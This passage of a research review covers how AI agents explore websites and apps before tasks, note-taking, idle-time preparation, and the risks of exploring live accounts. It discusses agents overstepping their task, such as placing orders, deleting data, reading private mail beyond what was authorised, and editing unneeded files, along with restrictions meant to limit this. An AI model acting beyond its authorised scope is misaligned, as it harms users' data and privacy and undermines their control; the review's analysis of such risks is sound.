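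The training also teaches skills that carry over to other sites. Murty and colleagues trained a model only on WebArena's self-hosted sites and tested it on WebVoyager, which uses live sites. It scored 28.1%, an improvement about three quarters as large as that from exploring the live sites themselves. A model trained only on live sites scored 9.5% on WebArena, a little over half of the improvement from exploring WebArena's own sites. Much of what these models learn is therefore how to browse, and the rest is knowledge of particular sites.

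What agents learn by exploring some sites or apps transfers only partly to others. Gandhi and Neubig's model scored only 5.3% on 300 tasks across 136 live websites, compared with 21.7% on the sites it had explored. Sun and colleagues had better results on AndroidControl, a benchmark that covers 833 apps, 20 of which their agent had explored. Training raised the agent's success rate on high-level instructions from 28.9% to 44.5%.

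Exploring first also seems to produce better training examples than inventing tasks from a first screen. Sun and colleagues trained the same model on 1,000 examples of each kind, and it scored 17.4% on AndroidWorld with exploration and 6.3% without. In a smaller controlled test by Murty and colleagues, the scores on WebArena were 7.2% with exploration and 4.2% without. But a model trained on Gandhi and Neubig's examples, for which the agent proposed its tasks before attempting them, scored 21.7%, while the same model trained on NNetNav's examples scored 18.8%. The benefit may come from looking around the site before settling on a task, rather than from whether the agent names the task before or after acting.

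In all these comparisons, the agents that invent tasks are also guessing what users will want, unlike task-directed explorers such as TIP. The results therefore don't show how exploring freely compares with exploring for a known task.

Collecting the data is fairly cheap. Gandhi and Neubig spent about $976, or 10 cents per successful example. Pahuja and colleagues spent about $26,000 on 94,000 successful examples, or 28 cents each. Newer work collects more data from each application. *Scaling Synthetic Task Generation for Agents via Exploration* (2025) uses exploration to generate 20,000 tasks in 20 Android apps and 10,000 in 13 Ubuntu applications. Training on the Android tasks raises success by 13–20%.

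### Keeping notes instead

An agent can also write down what it finds and read its notes when it is given a task, with no further training. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Adaptation for LLM Agents via Environment Interaction*, had GPT-4.1 explore each WebArena site in ten episodes of up to 30 steps, imitating a different invented user each time. After every action, GPT-4.1 wrote a rule, such as "clicking Go opens a calendar". Another model then removed the trivial and repeated rules.

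With these notes, GPT-4.1's success rate on tasks that involve several sites rose from 2% to 23%. It also rose on the discussion forum and the map, but fell by 3 or 4 points on each of the other three sites. Chen and colleagues suggest that notes about a site that behaves as expected add little and lengthen the model's input.

With the notes, GPT-4.1's reported overall success rate rose from 30% to 35%. If we weight each site's rate by its number of tasks, however, the averages are 33.8% without the notes and 34.6% with them, a difference of about seven tasks out of 812. GPT-4.1 completed about 14 more tasks on the forum, 10 more that span several sites and 3 more on the map, but about 20 fewer on the other three sites. A weaker model, GPT-4o mini, improved on all five individual sites. Exploring used about 7 million tokens (words or parts of words) per site, or about 43,000 for each task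 in the benchmark.

Notes can also do harm if the explorer is poor. In Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026), *Look Before You Leap*, different models explored three text-based simulators for up to 100 steps without a task and summarised what they found. The same small model, Qwen3-4B, then used each summary to carry out tasks. The table shows how much of a checklist of places, objects and possible actions each explorer found, and how its notes changed the small model's success rate:

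| Explorer | Share of checklist found | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22% | −0.7 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 29% | −2.2 points |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 31% | −1.7 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 49% | +2.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90% | +8.6 points |

Training only on tasks made Qwen3-4B worse at exploring, reducing the share of the checklist it found from 29% to 19%. Ye and colleagues then alternated task training with training that rewards the model for covering the checklist. Without exploring first, the resulting model succeeded on 77.2% of tasks, compared with 73.9% for the model trained only on tasks. Exploring first raised its success rate to 79.5%, so more than half of the total improvement appeared even when the agent went straight to the task. The method requires someone to prepare a checklist for the training environments, and therefore to decide in advance what is worth finding.

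In *Not All Graphs Are Maps*, Orsini, Ayyoubzadeh and colleagues (2026) explored six phone apps and stored a description of each screen with a route to it. They then tested agents on 84 tasks, measuring only whether they reached the right screen. These descriptions and routes raised one model's success from 52.4% to 58.3% and another's from 59.5% to 71.4%, but neither gain was statistically significant. The exploration had missed the right screen for 29 tasks. Messy routes were also a problem, since replacing them with handmade ones raised the second model's success to 79.8%.

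Such a map is useful as long as the app stays the same. *UI-KOBE* (2026) builds one from 300 steps in each app and reuses it for all later tasks. *WebChallenger* (2026) uses a fixed procedure to choose which pages of a website to visit, so the exploration needs no guidance from a language model.

Task-directed exploration can also leave reusable notes. The agent in *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) starts with a task it can't complete, experiments to get past the obstacle, and writes instructions. A separate agent tests the instructions, which then go into a library for later tasks. This limits exploration to problems that have come up, but the first user to encounter each problem has to wait while the agent experiments.

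### Thinking before the question arrives

An agent can also prepare without acting. Lin, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Sleep-time Compute*, split mathematics problems into background information and a question. While the model is idle, it receives only the background, draws conclusions that might be useful, and rewrites the background to include them. On two sets of problems, the model needed about a fifth as many tokens after the question arrived to reach the same accuracy as it did without this preparation.

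This doesn't count the tokens used in preparation. Let s be that number, and let B and b be the tokens needed for each answer without and with preparation. Lin and colleagues assume that a token costs ten times as much when a user is waiting, so preparing for n questions is cheaper if

10 × n × (B − b) > s.

Suppose preparation takes 20,000 tokens and shortens each answer from 1,000 tokens to 200. If answer tokens cost ten times as much as preparation tokens, this saves the equivalent of 8,000 preparation tokens per question, and preparation is worthwhile from the third question on. If all tokens cost the same, it breaks even only at 25 questions. In the paper's experiments, with the tenfold weighting and ten questions about the same background, the average cost per question fell by a factor of up to 2.5.

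Preparation helped more as questions became easier to predict. Lin and colleagues measured predictability by having another language model calculate how likely each question was, given the background, and sorted the questions into five groups. When the model could reason at length after seeing the question, preparing no longer helped and sometimes made the answers slightly worse, perhaps because the prepared text contained irrelevant conclusions.

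This matches the rule at the start for when early inspection is worthwhile. Predictable questions have a high q, and a model with plenty of time to answer has a low g because it gains little from preparing. *Anticipate and Learn* (2026) applies similar reasoning in an agent that predicts what the user will need next and spends idle time only on needs that seem likely, valuable and not yet covered by what it knows.

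### Exploring live accounts

Unlike thinking ahead, clicking can change things outside the model. An agent that explores a real account might send a message, place an order, delete a file or read private letters. While exploring, Pahuja and colleagues' agents came up with tasks that include buying a sofa and sharing an article on Twitter. *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026) lists spamming, policy violations and accidental changes to data among the risks of training on real services.

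The safest solution is to explore where mistakes do no harm. *Recreated Websites* trains agents on copies of sites, Sun and colleagues use virtual environments, and Orsini and colleagues use test phones with disposable accounts. However, a copy has to match the original closely, and a disposable account lacks the years of messages and orders that an agent would find in a real user's account.

On live sites, researchers mostly restrict what the agent may do. Murty and colleagues prohibited logging in and submitting content. Pahuja and colleagues told their agents to stop at login prompts, payment requests and CAPTCHAs. The exploration prompt in *WebWorld* (2026) rules out submitting forms, posting, paying, deleting and registering. *InSTA* (2025) limits the agent to ten actions per site.

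A rule in a prompt works only if the model follows it, and an agent without a login can read little private data anyway. These precautions also leave gaps in what the agent learns. Pahuja and colleagues acknowledge that they have too little data from sites that require a login.

Software can enforce a limit more reliably when the task is known. In *ClawBench* (2026), agents carry out assigned tasks on live websites. For each task, people identify in advance the one server request that would have an irreversible effect, and the software blocks it. *ClawBench* notes that arbitrary browsing can still have side effects. An agent exploring without a task could press any button on the site, so someone would have to find and block every dangerous request.

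One compromise is to explore everything up to the last step. Orsini and colleagues point out that many tasks share the route to a screen and differ only in what the user does there. An agent can learn the way to the privacy settings without changing any of them. To do this, it has to recognise which actions are harmless. *WebGuard* (2025) provides training data for this, with human risk ratings for individual actions on 193 websites. It counts typing a review as safe, for example, as long as the agent doesn't submit it. *Improving Proficiency and Efficiency of Android GUI Agents via Self-Generating Tool Actions* (2026) requires the notes on each app to list safe ways to inspect it and controls that are risky or change something.

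An agent with access to a real account can cause harm just by reading. Its notes from a mailbox may contain medical or financial details, which would stay in its memory or training data even if no task ever needed them.

### Developers' rules

Developers also publish rules about how far their models may go beyond a task. OpenAI's September 2025 Model Spec, since revised, states that a model should agree with the user on acceptable sub-goals and side effects before it works alone for long. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models states that Claude should stay within what people have asked and authorised it to do, and should consider pausing for confirmation just before a potentially destructive action.

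Under these rules, a company can still have an agent explore its software, because exploring is then the assigned task, but the rules count against an agent exploring on its own initiative. An agent asked to correct one invoice, for example, has no authority to read the rest of the company's mail in case it proves useful later.

### Which kind of agent does more damage

None of these studies measures whether agents that explore freely do more harm than agents that seek information only for a task. The closest evidence comes from a software experiment by Lin and colleagues, in which an agent could study a code repository before learning which feature to add. This preparation helped when the agent did little reasoning afterwards, but with a lot of reasoning, the agent that had not prepared did better, and a larger share of the files it changed needed changing. Lin and colleagues suggest that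 the prepared agent tended to edit more files because it had looked at more. Unnecessary edits are a mild harm, but of the kind that the safety case for task-directed exploration predicts.

Ye and colleagues' results suggest that training agents only on tasks also carries a risk. When these agents failed, 63% of their actions were repeats, and they never recovered from an error. The repeat rate was 25% for agents also trained to explore. Repeating an action only wastes a step in a text simulator, but on a live site it could place the same order twice.

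Researchers could compare the two kinds of agent directly, and fairly easily, on copies of websites. They could give both the same number of actions on the same copy of an online shop, then check its database for orders, messages and deletions that nobody had requested. They would have to count harm during later tasks as well as during exploration, since an agent that explores more at first might make fewer mistakes afterwards.
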